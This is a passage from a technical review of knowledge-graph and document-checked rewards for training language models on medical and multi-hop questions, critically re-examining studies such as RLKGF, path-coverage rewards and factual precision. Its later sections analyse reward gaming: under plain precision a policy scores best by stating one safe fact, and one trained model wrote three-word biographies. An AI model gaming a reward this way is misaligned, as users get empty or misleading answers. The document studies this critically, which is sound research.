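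The other score comes from a graph convolutional network, which represents each node as a vector and mixes it with the vectors of its neighbours. Two rounds of mixing let information travel two edges. The cosine similarity between a symptom's vector and a disease's vector measures how related they are, and another softmax gives the similarity score R_s. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = μ · R_s + (1 − μ) · R_p

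The weight μ could be learned, but a small fixed value worked better, so the walk has the most influence. PPO then trains the policy on the reward for the disease the policy names.

### An example with two symptoms and two diseases

Suppose the graph contains three triples: gastroparesis causes nausea, gastroenteritis causes nausea, and gastroenteritis causes diarrhoea. A patient reports both symptoms.

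Start the walk at nausea. After one update, nausea has probability 0.30 and each disease has 0.35. After two updates, the diseases are still level at 0.105 each, but 0.1225 has moved on from gastroenteritis to diarrhoea. Diarrhoea's only edge leads back to gastroenteritis, so in the third update gastroenteritis pulls ahead, with 0.319 against 0.234. The long-run values are:

| Walk starts at | Gastroparesis | Gastroenteritis |
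|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 0.177 | 0.235 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.057 | 0.354 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.294 |

A temperature setting controls how much the softmax stretches such differences. At a temperature of 1, the averages become 0.46 and 0.54, which barely separates the diseases. At 0.1, they become 0.15 and 0.85.

The similarity score here comes from the simplest possible network, which has a distinct starting vector for each node and no learned weights. The average similarity to the two symptoms is 0.62 for gastroparesis and 0.87 for gastroenteritis. The same softmax (temperature 0.1) turns these into 0.08 and 0.92. With μ = 0.1, the policy receives a reward of 0.86 for answering "gastroenteritis" and 0.14 for "gastroparesis".

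The example also shows a weakness of the walk, which gives higher scores to diseases with more recorded symptoms. Each disease has one edge to nausea, yet gastroenteritis scores higher even for a patient who reports only nausea (0.59 against 0.41 with the same settings), because it is also linked to diarrhoea. A doctor would treat the absence of diarrhoea as evidence against gastroenteritis. Yan and colleagues' prompts do include symptoms that the patient denies, such as "no back pain", but their formulas don't treat these separately.

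The walk also ignores relation labels. This is harmless when the graph has only one relation, but in a broader graph the walk would not distinguish *treats* from *worsens*. It can also score a nearby node above the correct answer. In the two-triple graph from the running example, a walk from diabetes mellitus gives gastroparesis 0.41 and metoclopramide 0.14, although the question asks for the drug. Limiting the candidates to drugs would fix that case, but not a case where a drug for some other condition is closer. Zeng and colleagues warn against assuming that the shortest path is the most useful evidence. In their tests on medical exam questions, adding longer paths between question and answer to the prompt helped more than adding shorter ones. Those tests concern prompts, not rewards, but they give some reason to doubt that closeness measures relevance in general.

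Finally, the reward depends only on which disease the policy names. The prompt asks for a diagnosis without an explanation, so the system has no reasoning to check. *Lung-R1* (2026), a later model for lung disease, also scores the reasoning. Half of its reward depends on whether the diagnosis is correct, a quarter on whether the graph supports the claims in the reasoning, and a quarter on whether the relations run in the right direction. But unlike RLKGF, it needs a correct diagnosis for each training case.

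### Results against AI feedback and supervised training

Yan and colleagues tested RLKGF on four Chinese diagnosis datasets. Three of them, MZ, DXY and GMD, are public and cover 4, 5 and 12 diseases. They built the fourth, MED-D, from unpublished hospital records to rule out earlier exposure of the models to the data. It covers 20 diseases and averages 17.6 symptoms per patient, more than three times as many as the others. They trained seven models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They compared RLKGF with RLAIF based on preferences from GPT-4o-mini, and used no human preferences in any experiment.

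RLKGF's reported average lead over RLAIF was 5.67 percentage points on GMD, 10.73 on DXY, 8.38 on MZ and 1.21 on MED-D, though the individual results on MED-D average to 2.12. A few large differences inflate these averages. Half of the total gain on DXY comes from Qwen1.5-4B, which reached 68.9% with RLKGF and 31.4% with RLAIF. RLAIF brought Qwen1.5-4B to 62.5% when Qwen2.5-72B supplied the preferences instead of GPT-4o-mini.

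Yan and colleagues tried three preference models with five of the policies on the public datasets. If RLAIF is represented by its best result from the three models in each comparison, RLKGF's average lead for these policies falls from 7.4 to 3.6 points on GMD, from 12.8 to 5.2 on DXY and from 5.8 to 5.1 on MZ. Picking the best model after seeing the results favours RLAIF, but RLKGF still scores higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Its advantage therefore seems real but smaller than in the headline results.

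Removing either the walk or the similarity score lowers performance by only about 1.5 to 2.7 points on average. The two drops are nearly the same size, though Yan and colleagues conclude that the graph's structure generally matters more than the similarity score.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B show how the method compares with other ways of using the same knowledge:

| Accuracy (%) | GMD | DXY | MZ | MED-D |
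|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.6 | 45.3 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| RLAIF | 67.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 36.0 |
| RLKGF | 71.1 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 38.0 |
| SFT on correct diagnoses | 75.5 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 48.2 |
| Untrained, with the patient's triples in the prompt | 70.5 | 65.0 | 66.5 | 46.7 |
| No language model: highest walk-and-similarity score | 79.1 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 80.5 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that SFT remains the most effective way to add knowledge, especially with plenty of data. Full SFT beat RLKGF for all seven models on GMD and MED-D, which have thousands of dialogues. It beat RLKGF for three models on DXY, which has only 526 dialogues, and for two on MZ, which has only 710.

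SFT did much worse than RLKGF on data from a different source. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.3% on DXY before training. After training on GMD, it scored 61.2% with RLKGF and 36.8% with SFT. This is the paper's best evidence for using the graph as a reward, but it comes from one model and one pair of datasets.

Putting the triples in Qwen2.5-3B's prompt, without any training, beat RLKGF on MZ and MED-D. On GMD, all seven models did better with RLKGF and triples in the prompt than with RLKGF alone.

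### Reading the answer straight from the graph

The last row of the table, for MED-D, is the least favourable to the method. Picking the disease with the highest graph score is right 80.5% of the time, but Qwen2.5-3B reaches only 38.0% after training on those scores. A policy that fully maximised the reward would always name the highest-scoring disease, so it would also reach 80.5%. The reward favours the wrong disease for about a fifth of patients, but most of the shortfall from perfect accuracy comes from the policy failing to learn to pick the highest-scoring disease.

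There are several plausible reasons. Yan and colleagues note that the scores may move closer together as the number of candidate diseases grows. If the right disease scored 0.08 and a wrong one 0.05, the difference would give PPO only a weak training signal. GRPO normalises rewards, so small differences would be less of a problem, but nobody seems to have tried it with this reward. Exploration could also be a problem, since a policy that rarely names the right disease rarely receives the higher reward for it. The task is also hard for small models whatever the training signal. SFT brought Qwen2.5-3B to only 48.2% on MED-D, and GPT-4o-mini scored 53.5% without further training.

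However, the 80.5% probably overstates the graph's accuracy. The researchers manually aligned the names in MED-D with standard terms, so the graph gets a clean list of symptoms, without the linking errors that a verifier would make on free text. The graph also seems to contain every link between a disease and a symptom in the datasets. If some of those links came from test patients, its accuracy on new patients would be lower.

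Even so, querying the graph directly is probably better for anyone who has such a graph and needs diagnoses from a fixed list. Training a policy makes more sense if it has to handle cases the graph doesn't cover, so the transfer result matters more than accuracy on the original dataset.

### When links are missing

Yan and colleagues also tested the method on DXY with a separate Chinese medical graph that had only 53% of the dataset's disease–symptom links. Accuracy was 52%:

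| Disease | Links covered (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory infection | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Allergic rhinitis | 62.5 | 88.9 |
| Pneumonia | 55.2 | 29.4 |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| Paediatric diarrhoea | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| All five | 52.7 | 52.4 |

They conclude that diseases with lower coverage have much lower accuracy, but this holds only roughly. Pneumonia has better coverage than hand, foot and mouth disease but about half the accuracy, and the disease with the best coverage is not the most accurate. With so few diseases and only 526 dialogues in the dataset, some of this could be noise.

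Which links are missing may also matter more than how many. Pneumonia shares cough and fever with other respiratory infections, whereas hand, foot and mouth disease causes a characteristic rash, so one distinctive link could be more useful than several common ones. Yan and colleagues describe a failure from GMD that fits this explanation. A patient had a cough, a blocked and runny nose, throat discomfort and fever. The trained model diagnosed rhinitis, but the doctor had diagnosed pneumonia. The graph links both diseases to most of those symptoms.

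Uneven coverage is worse for a reward than uniformly low coverage, because the policy learns to avoid a disease that has lost a larger share of its links than the others, even when that disease is the right answer. If every disease lost the same share, their ranking might stay the same.

### Learning which paths to reward

Yan and colleagues chose their scoring formula by hand. Other researchers train a model to recognise good paths. They rarely have paths that an expert has labelled good or bad, so they construct the labels from something else.

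The easiest way to label a path is by whether it ends at the correct answer. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a program to find the medical concepts in 326 progress notes from intensive care patients. From each concept, they followed every path of up to two hops in a graph based on UMLS. They counted a path as valid if it ended at one of the patient's recorded diagnoses. This gave 27,535 training examples.

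They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to judge such paths. The tasks included picking the one valid path out of ten, finding all the valid paths, and completing a partial path. They compared eight training methods, including SFT, GRPO and averaging the weights of two trained models. Some methods produced models that judged paths well, but the skill transferred only weakly to summarising a patient's diagnoses and answering medical exam questions.

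The labels may be part of the reason, because a path that reaches the right diagnosis through an irrelevant concept counts as valid, like the path from Obama to Hawaii by way of McCain. Khatwani and colleagues also measured path judging by word overlap with the reference output, so a path ending in "type 2 diabetes" could score nearly as well as the correct one ending in "type 1 diabetes". The experiment tested whether a model that learns to judge paths becomes better at diagnosis itself. It didn't test whether the model's judgments could train another model, so the weak transfer doesn't prove that the judges would make poor reward models.

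Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward on Path*, also start from correct answers but don't assume that every path to an answer is good. In the earlier question about which drug treats the stomach disorder that diabetes can cause, one path goes through gastroparesis to metoclopramide. If the graph also links diabetes to nausea, and nausea to metoclopramide and three other drugs, then the path through nausea reaches metoclopramide too, but three of the four drugs it retrieves are wrong.

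Gao and colleagues train a small network that reads the question and a sequence of relations, and gives the sequence a score s. For each correct answer, they group all the paths that reach it and compute

ŷ = Σ ω_i · σ(s_i), with ω_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

where σ squeezes a score into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes ŷ towards 1, and one good path is enough. With scores of 2 and −1, for example, ŷ is 0.85, although the plain average of σ(s) is only 0.57. Training also penalises each path in proportion to the share of wrong entities it retrieves. Two paths that happen to retrieve the same answers for one question can still end up with different scores, because the network learns from other questions where they retrieve different ones.

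These scores are used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write relation paths. The model first learns to reproduce paths from the graph, with higher-scoring paths given more weight. GRPO then trains it further, with a reward of σ(s) if the path reaches a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Because the model writes sequences of relations instead of prose, a program can follow them exactly without extracting claims or linking names. GPT-4o then answers the question using what the paths retrieve.

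Gao and colleagues report their main results on WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), two sets of questions about a general knowledge graph. Their method reaches an F1 of 81.9 on WebQSP and 62.8 on CWQ, where F1 combines the share of the system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. The best earlier method that learned only from answers reached 79.5 and 61.2, and the best methods that also used a language model to refine the training signal reached 80.7 and 62.5.

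GRPO contributed little of this, since the weighted imitation stage alone reached 80.8 and 61.5. GRPO without that stage reached only 44.9 and 37.2, probably because an untrained model seldom writes a valid path, so most of its attempts earn no reward. GRPO's contribution also depended on the choice of reward. When Gao and colleagues gave equal reward to every path that reached an answer, GRPO brought no improvement over imitation alone.

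They also tested the scores directly on training questions with several paths to the answer. The network ranked the reference path first for 90.2% of WebQSP questions and 71.8% of CWQ questions, compared with 88.6% and 56.5% for GPT-4o. The network had an advantage because it had already been trained on the answers to those questions, though not on which path was the reference.

A score for a whole path can hide a bad step. If a reward model averages its step scores, a path with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.95 gets 0.74, despite a step that is almost certainly wrong. *SCPRM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the scores instead, which gives 0.09. But multiplication also penalises long paths, since two steps at 0.9 give 0.81 and five give 0.59. *SCPRM* therefore adds a second term that estimates how well the path so far matches the types of entity the question calls for, such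 as disease, then gene, then microRNA (a small molecule that regulates genes).

Their model learns from pairs of good and flawed paths. For CWQ, GPT-4o-mini translated each question's database query into a good path, and the researchers made the flawed one by swapping in a random entity or relation. Such errors may be easier to spot than those a language model would make. The medical and legal pairs contrast paths that have supporting evidence with paths that don't follow the question's logic.

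With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the reward model preferred the good path in 95.3% of medical pairs, 88.1% of legal pairs and 81.9% of CWQ pairs. An ordinary step-by-step reward model did so in 91.8%, 86.7% and 80.2%. Chen and colleagues used their reward model to guide a search through the graph, not to train a policy. On average, the search found a correct answer 1.18 percentage points more often than the best competing method that prompted GPT-4o-mini. The gains on the three datasets were 1.96, 1.06 and 0.51 points, and the standard deviations of the search's own results were 1.89, 2.24 and 3.27. The advantage in search could therefore easily be noise.

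### Scoring prose with a model of the graph

Path scores don't apply directly to ordinary written reasoning. In *OCEAN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid matching sentences to triples by training a small language model to write as if it were following a graph. They sampled paths from Wikidata5M, a large general graph, and used GPT-4 to turn each path into prose. GPT-4 also wrote questions whose answer was the last entity on the path, then tried to answer them from the prose. The share of questions it answered correctly became the path's weight in training. They trained GPT-2 Medium, an old model, on about 6,000 such examples and call the result a knowledge graph policy.

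They then had larger models write reasoning for questions from CWQ, and trained each one on its own stored text to increase an estimated value. In simplified form, this is

V = average over tokens of [π_θ(token) / λ(token)] · log π_ref(token)

λ is the probability under the graph policy for tokens that name entities and under the reference model for all other tokens.

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so no token can increase V. Suppose the trained model and the reference model both give an entity token a probability of 0.5. If the graph policy also gives it 0.5, the token contributes −0.69. If the graph policy gives it 0.01, the token contributes −34.7. The formula therefore penalizes entities most when the graph policy gives them a low probability. This could discourage invented facts, but it would also discourage true facts that GPT-2 Medium never learned.

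The results suggest that V and accuracy are only loosely related. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, V for Mistral-7B rose from −19.1 to −3.1. Its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 27.2% with the articles in the prompt and fell from 28.1% to 27.5% without them. On StrategyQA, another set of multi-step questions, V rose for all four models that Wu and colleagues trained, but accuracy with supporting text fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. Gemma-2 improved by 5.1 points on average over five commonsense tests, while the other three models changed by less than one point.

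Wu and colleagues stress that their method largely preserves a model's existing abilities, whereas SFT often damages them. SFT on the answers to the same CWQ questions cut Llama-3's accuracy on HotpotQA from 32.8% to 8.2%. Yan and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved an SFT model to a new dataset. But the SFT baseline was trained on answers without any reasoning, which may explain part of its drop. A fairer test would fine-tune the models on the GPT-4 prose used to train the graph policy.

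## Rewards for reasoning along a path of facts

OCEAN had to train a separate model to judge prose because its training questions came without a list of the facts that a good answer should use. Kansal and Jha instead pick a path in the graph first and have a language model write a question about it, so every question comes with the chain of facts that leads to its answer. They can then score the reasoning just by comparing it with that chain.

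### From a path to a question

The process, which Dedhia, Kansal and Jha developed in 2025, follows a chosen number of connected triples and passes them to a language model. The model writes a multiple-choice question whose answer lies at the end of the path. Fonseka and Jha describe their version in detail:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash turns the path into a short patient story with one correct option and three plausible wrong ones. The prompt tells it to avoid questions that a single fact would answer.
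2. A small Qwen model removes questions with repeated or nearly identical options.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes out the reasoning that links the question to the answer.
4. Two larger Qwen models check that the answer follows from the story and the path, and that the path supports every claim in the reasoning. A question survives only if both approve it.

One of their questions comes from the triple (delayed gastric emptying, associated finding of, gastroparesis) and a few related triples. The question describes a man with long-standing diabetes, chronic nausea and a normal endoscopy, and asks which finding would confirm the diagnosis. The answer is a scan that shows slow stomach emptying. The question doesn't name gastroparesis, so the model has to infer it.

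Some paths make poor questions, so Stephen and Jha penalise the most connected 1% of nodes, which tend to be too generic, and give less weight to vague relations such as *associated with*. They also drop any path whose two ends share a direct edge, because that one triple could replace the whole chain.

The path may still differ from the reasoning needed to answer the question. In a five-hop example from Kansal and Jha, a teenager with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, struggles to eat during chemotherapy. Her doctor is considering drugs to rebuild muscle, and the model must identify what matters most in that decision. The answer is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus, so she would need contraception. The path from Ewing's sarcoma to the steroid oxandrolone runs through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, a cancer drug. Neither is relevant to this patient, and the trained model answers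 correctly without mentioning them. The number of hops in the graph can therefore differ from the number of steps in the argument.

### Scoring the reasoning

Let T(P) be the set of words in the names of the path's entities, and T(r) the set of words in the model's reasoning. Path coverage is the share of the path's words that appear in the reasoning:

coverage = |T(r) ∩ T(P)| / |T(P)|

The path reward is

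R_path = φ · min(1.2 · coverage + 0.3 · [at least two hits], 1.5)

The bracket equals 1 if at least two of the path's words appear and 0 otherwise. The factor φ lowers the reward for repetitive text. The cap of 1.5 has no effect, because 1.2 and 0.3 add up to 1.5. Kansal and Jha add 0.1 to this reward if the final answer is correct and subtract 1 if it is wrong.

For example, the entity names on the path from diabetes mellitus through gastroparesis to metoclopramide contain four words. If the model chooses metoclopramide and reasons, "Diabetes can damage the stomach's nerves and cause gastroparesis, which metoclopramide treats," three of the four words appear, so coverage is 0.75. The path reward is 1.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the correct answer brings the total to 1.3. Adding the word "mellitus" would raise the total to 1.6. Writing "Reglan" for metoclopramide would lower it to 1.0, although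 the claim would be just as true. The same reasoning with a wrong final answer would still receive 0.2. In both follow-up studies, the model receives the path reward only when its answer is correct.

Such small differences can have a large effect because Kansal and Jha sample only two outputs per question. If their rewards differ, the GRPO formula gives the output with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. Suppose both outputs choose metoclopramide, but one writes "diabetes" and the other "diabetes mellitus". Training then penalizes the first as much as it would penalize a wrong answer paired with a right one. The weights 1.2 and 0.3 matter only when they change which output gets the higher reward.

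The paper is inconsistent about what the reward counts. In the text, the bonus requires a mention of two distinct entities, but the formula counts words, so "diabetes mellitus" alone would earn it. The pseudocode describes a stricter method that extracts triples from the reasoning and verifies them against the path. The two methods would score "gastroparesis causes diabetes mellitus" differently. The sentence contains every word of the first triple's entities, so it would earn full credit for them under the formula, but as a triple it runs in the wrong direction. Both follow-up studies describe word overlap, so Kansal and Jha probably used it too.

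### Results on medical questions

Kansal and Jha generated 24,660 training questions from paths of one to three hops. They trained Qwen3-14B with supervised fine-tuning on 19,660 of them and with GRPO on the other 5,000. The comparison model received supervised fine-tuning on all 24,660, so both models were trained on the same questions. The test, ICD-Bench, has 3,675 questions from paths of two to five hops, across 15 disease categories.

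The model trained with the reward answered 83.62% of questions correctly, compared with 75.95% for the model trained with SFT alone. Its lead was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, and neither model had trained on paths that long. On the questions rated hardest, the model trained with the reward scored 56.75%, compared with 48.93% for SFT alone and 19.94% for the untrained model. Kansal and Jha take the growing lead on longer paths as evidence that the reward teaches the model to combine facts.

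The improvement is large, but it's hard to say how much of it comes from the path reward, because there was no 14-billion-parameter run with a reward for correct answers alone. On an 8-billion-parameter model, such a run reached 79.54%, compared with 70.86% for SFT and 82.20% with the path term added, so most of the gain there came without the path term. SFT also updated only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA), while reinforcement learning updated every weight. When Kansal and Jha restricted reinforcement learning to the small matrices on the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was only 66.75%, below SFT. An SFT baseline that updates every weight would show how much this difference matters.

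Longer paths also don't seem to make questions harder. The trained model scored highest on five-hop questions, at 89.33%, well above its overall average. This fits the example of the teenager with Ewing's sarcoma, where much of the path was unnecessary, and it weakens the case that success on long paths shows that the model reasons in long chains.

Kansal and Jha report that their model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy stalled or fell as paths grew longer. Newer models have superseded both, and neither had trained on questions from this graph. QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter medical model trained on similar questions through SFT, is a closer comparison. Each model answered every question 16 times and was scored on its most common answer. Kansal and Jha's smaller model scored 59.05% on the hardest questions, against 49.69% for QwQ-Med-3. It led by less than 2 points at the three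 middle levels of difficulty and trailed by 2.5 points on the easiest questions.

They also tested whether the order of the options mattered. Shuffling the wrong options lowered accuracy by 1.17 points, slightly more than the 1.04-point drop for SFT alone. But the correct option stayed in place, so this test could not reveal a preference for a particular letter. Fonseka and Jha later shuffled all four options, and each model's average accuracy changed by less than one point.

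### Neuroscience, gastroparesis and diabetes

Both follow-up studies trained Qwen3-14B on short paths and tested it on paths of three to five hops. Stephen and Jha used the graph they built from a neuroscience textbook, with 1,000 test questions per path length. Fonseka and Jha used their two disease graphs, with 8,000 questions per length. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The questions in the two disease rows were written from a path and supporting triples from the same passages.

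| Test and model | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience: untrained | 81.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Neuroscience: SFT | 88.7 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| Neuroscience: SFT, then path reward | 90.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| Neuroscience: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.9 | 85.2 | 82.2 |
| Gastroparesis: untrained | 90.00 | 87.00 | 83.50 |
| Gastroparesis: SFT | 96.59 | 93.65 | 90.18 |
| Gastroparesis: SFT, then path reward | 96.75 | 93.94 | 90.59 |
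| Gastroparesis: SFT, repair, then path reward | 98.70 | 96.15 | 93.39 |
| Diabetes: untrained | 89.76 | 86.79 | 81.86 |
| Diabetes: SFT | 95.85 | 93.92 | 89.96 |
| Diabetes: SFT, then path reward | 95.99 | 94.35 | 90.21 |
| Diabetes: SFT, repair, then path reward | 98.79 | 97.51 | 93.95 |

In neuroscience, SFT added 9.2 points on average and reinforcement learning added another 2.2. The SFT model alone beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stephen and Jha emphasise that reinforcement learning helped most at five hops (3.2 points, compared with 2.0 at three hops and 1.6 at four). With 1,000 questions per path length, the differences between these gains could easily be due to chance. Unlike in the earlier medical study, the model trained with the reward had also seen 5,000 more questions than the SFT model.

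In the disease study's main comparison, which covers both diseases and two ways of writing questions, reinforcement learning straight after SFT added only 0.10 to 1.21 points. It added 1.31 to 3.26 points when it followed a repair stage, in which Fonseka and Jha retrained the model on single facts it still got wrong. Each test had 8,000 questions, so the larger gains are unlikely to be sampling noise. But the untrained model already scored above 80% on every test, which left much less room for improvement than on the hardest questions in ICD-Bench.

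Neither follow-up includes a run that rewards only correct answers, so neither shows what the path term contributes. The published reasoning doesn't settle this either. Stephen and Jha present one answer as closely following its path from local interneurons (nerve cells with short connections) through the cerebellum to voluntary movement, but the quoted reasoning mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum. Instead, it eliminates three options because the mice's reflexes and strength are intact, which is a sensible way to answer a multiple-choice question.

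The paper also lists recurring mistakes, without counting them. The model sometimes follows the wrong connection from an entity that has many, or confuses similar entities, such as two types of receptor. It can also name the right entities but get the relation wrong, for example by describing a modulating effect as inhibition. Path coverage can't discourage this last mistake because it ignores relations.

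### One graph for training, reward and test

In all three Princeton studies, the training questions, the reward and the test come from the same graph. Kansal and Jha do this deliberately, to keep training and evaluation consistent. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers match the graph, which makes them medically correct only where the graph is correct. For example, if the graph still listed cisapride as a treatment for gastroparesis, a general model whose answers reflected the drug's withdrawal would lose marks on the test.

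The filters in Fonseka and Jha's pipeline might miss such an error, because the graders check each answer against the path. Both graders are also Qwen models, like the model under test. Questions that Qwen models tend to accept may therefore be more likely to reach the test, which could be one reason the untrained model does so well.

The first sample question in Kansal and Jha, which illustrates the problem, is why a man with a tumour in his small intestine has low antibody levels. According to the answer key, he loses antibodies through the gut because of chronic diarrhoea and "complement hyperactivation", the overactivity of one branch of the immune system. But the question lists his levels of two complement proteins as normal, and nothing else in it suggests overactivity. A rare inherited syndrome does combine this kind of protein loss with complement hyperactivation, so the phrase may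 well have come from the graph. A model can still choose the right letter by elimination, but it gets no credit for detecting that the explanation doesn't fit.

The untrained model's score of 19.94% on the hardest questions is also suspicious, because random guessing would give 25%. The wrong options may be unusually tempting, or the graph's answers may differ from what the model learned from general medical text. In the second case, some of the improvement from training would come from learning the graph's peculiarities.

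Simple memorisation is a less likely explanation. The paper's main text claims that training and test questions are strictly separated by path and entity, but according to its appendix they may share entities and single triples, and most test questions share at least one triple with the training set. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions that shared none, and 78.4% where a full chain of three triples had appeared in training, though the latter group is only about 1% of the test, or roughly 37 questions. The model therefore doesn't seem to depend on having seen the particular facts. It could, however, have learned patterns in the question-writing model's output, such as how a correct option tends to differ from three invented ones, which would help it on test questions even when they shared no triples with the training set.

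Questions written without the graph, such as those in a medical licensing exam, would help to separate these explanations. Khatwani and colleagues' path judges transferred only weakly to exam questions and to summarising diagnoses. Kansal and Jha attribute this to the lack of a training curriculum that builds up from simple facts, and say their method overcomes the limitation. But they evaluate it only on ICD-Bench, so they don't show that it transfers any better. Stephen and Jha acknowledge that they have not tested open-ended questions or knowledge from outside their textbook.

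### Crediting whole triples

*Explore-on-Graph* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind RLKGF) uses question sets published earlier by other researchers. Its policy receives each question with the relevant part of a general knowledge graph and must find a route to the answer.

Most of these questions come without a reference path, so the researchers collect every path up to a maximum length between the entities in the question and the correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then discards paths that don't match the question's meaning, which should remove accidental connections like the one from Obama to Hawaii through McCain.

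The path reward is the share of reference triples whose head, relation and tail all appear in the reasoning exactly as written in the graph. The earlier sentence, "Diabetes can damage the stomach's nerves and cause gastroparesis, which metoclopramide treats," matches (metoclopramide, treats, gastroparesis). It does not match (diabetes mellitus, cause of, gastroparesis), because neither "diabetes mellitus" nor "cause of" appears in it. Its path reward is therefore 0.5, while its coverage was 0.75.

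Exact matching is practical here because the policy can copy names from its prompt. Kansal and Jha's model must recall the facts in its own words, so the same rule would often give it no reward. Exact matching still tests only wording, since the three parts can appear in any order and anywhere in the reasoning.

The total reward is

R = R_outcome + α · R_path

R_outcome is the F1 score of the policy's answers, so a partly correct list earns partial credit. The weight α sets how much the path counts. Yan and colleagues report that accuracy drops if α is too small or too large. Training uses only the outcome reward at first and adds the path reward in a second stage.

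They tested the two parts of the reward on CWQ and WebQSP. A hit means that the prediction includes at least one correct answer:

| Reward | CWQ hits (%) | CWQ F1 | WebQSP hits (%) | WebQSP F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and path | 82.6 | 73.9 | 92.8 | 81.3 |
| F1 only | 81.5 | 70.8 | 90.2 | 77.3 |
| Hits and path | 62.7 | 51.4 | 65.5 | 56.2 |

Removing the path reward lowered F1 by about 3 points on CWQ and 4 on WebQSP, but the WebQSP figure may be too high. Yan and colleagues trained two models, and the top row's CWQ scores nearly match their main results for Qwen2.5-7B, while its WebQSP scores match those for Llama-3.1-8B. If the WebQSP run without the path reward used Qwen2.5-7B, it should be compared with that model's main result of 90.7% hits and 78.1 F1. The path reward would have added only 0.5 points of hits and 0.8 of F1 in that case.

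The last row is puzzling because rewarding hits led to far fewer hits. Both models did better than this after SFT alone. The paper concludes that a finer measure of correctness is necessary, but that doesn't explain why training made the model worse.

The path reward seems to make the reasoning more direct. On CWQ, it cut the average output length from 2,067 to 1,528. The share of reference triples that the policy found rose from 0.615 after SFT to 0.689 with the outcome reward alone, and to 0.723 with both rewards. About two thirds of the total rise came from rewarding correct answers.

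Yan and colleagues also tested models on question sets not used in training. Reinforcement learning with both rewards beat SFT across four sets, two of which come from different graphs (Freebase and Wikidata). This is better evidence of transfer than a test generated from the training graph. But the policy still has the relevant facts in its prompt, so the results show that it can find a route through a new graph. They provide little evidence about whether a model would recall the facts correctly without a graph to consult.

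## Rewards from checking claims against documents

Path rewards only work for questions whose answers lie in a graph. A request such as "tell me about gastroparesis and its treatment" has no reference path or single right answer, but a collection of documents can still supply a reward. A verifier checks each claim in the output against retrieved passages and adds up the results to get the reward.

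### Factual precision

The usual way to add them up is factual precision, the share of claims that the passages support:

P = S / T

Here T is the number of claims in the output and S is the number of supported ones. Suppose the policy makes five claims:

1. Diabetes mellitus can cause gastroparesis.
2. Metoclopramide treats gastroparesis.
3. Metoclopramide can cause involuntary movements.
4. Erythromycin speeds up stomach emptying.
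5. Metoclopramide is safe for patients with a bowel obstruction.

If the retrieved passages support the first three, don't mention erythromycin, and warn against metoclopramide in bowel obstruction, then S = 3, T = 5 and P = 0.6.

The true claim about erythromycin lowers the score as much as the dangerous one about bowel obstruction, so precision follows the closed-world rule. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited VeriScore, a widely used program that splits text into claims and checks them against web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

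The choice of documents also affects the scores. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked claims from biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for models that write long answers, and the ranking of the models changed.

### Why one safe fact gets full marks

An answer that consists only of "Metoclopramide treats gastroparesis" has a precision of 1/1 = 1. An answer with 49 correct claims and one mistake gets 0.98, although it is far more useful. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer.

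Suppose the policy could make five claims, with chances of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 of being supported, and it starts with the safest:

| Claims stated | Expected S / T | Expected S / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

When the reward is plain precision, every further claim lowers the expected score, so the best strategy is to state only the safest fact. Some systems add 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an output contains no claims. This also raises the best number of claims from one to four. A policy with a large supply of safe claims does even better by stating many of them, since n correct claims earn n/(n + 1).

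Amatya and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with five published methods. A method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies (0.374, against 0.351 for the untrained model), but its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. Supervised fine-tuning on short answers had caused this brevity before reinforcement learning began, but the result is still an extreme example of precision favoring nearly empty answers.

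### KnowRL: checking the reasoning

Ren and colleagues apply precision to the model's reasoning instead of its answer. They worry that a reward for correct answers alone also reinforces invented reasoning that happens to end in the right place. Their system, KnowRL, checks the reasoning against Wikipedia and computes a reward with three parts:

R = r_format + r_correct + r_fact

- r_format is +1 if the output separates reasoning and answer as instructed, and −1 otherwise.
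- r_correct is +2 for a correct answer, +1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.
- r_fact is the share of supported claims in the reasoning, or 0 if it contains none.

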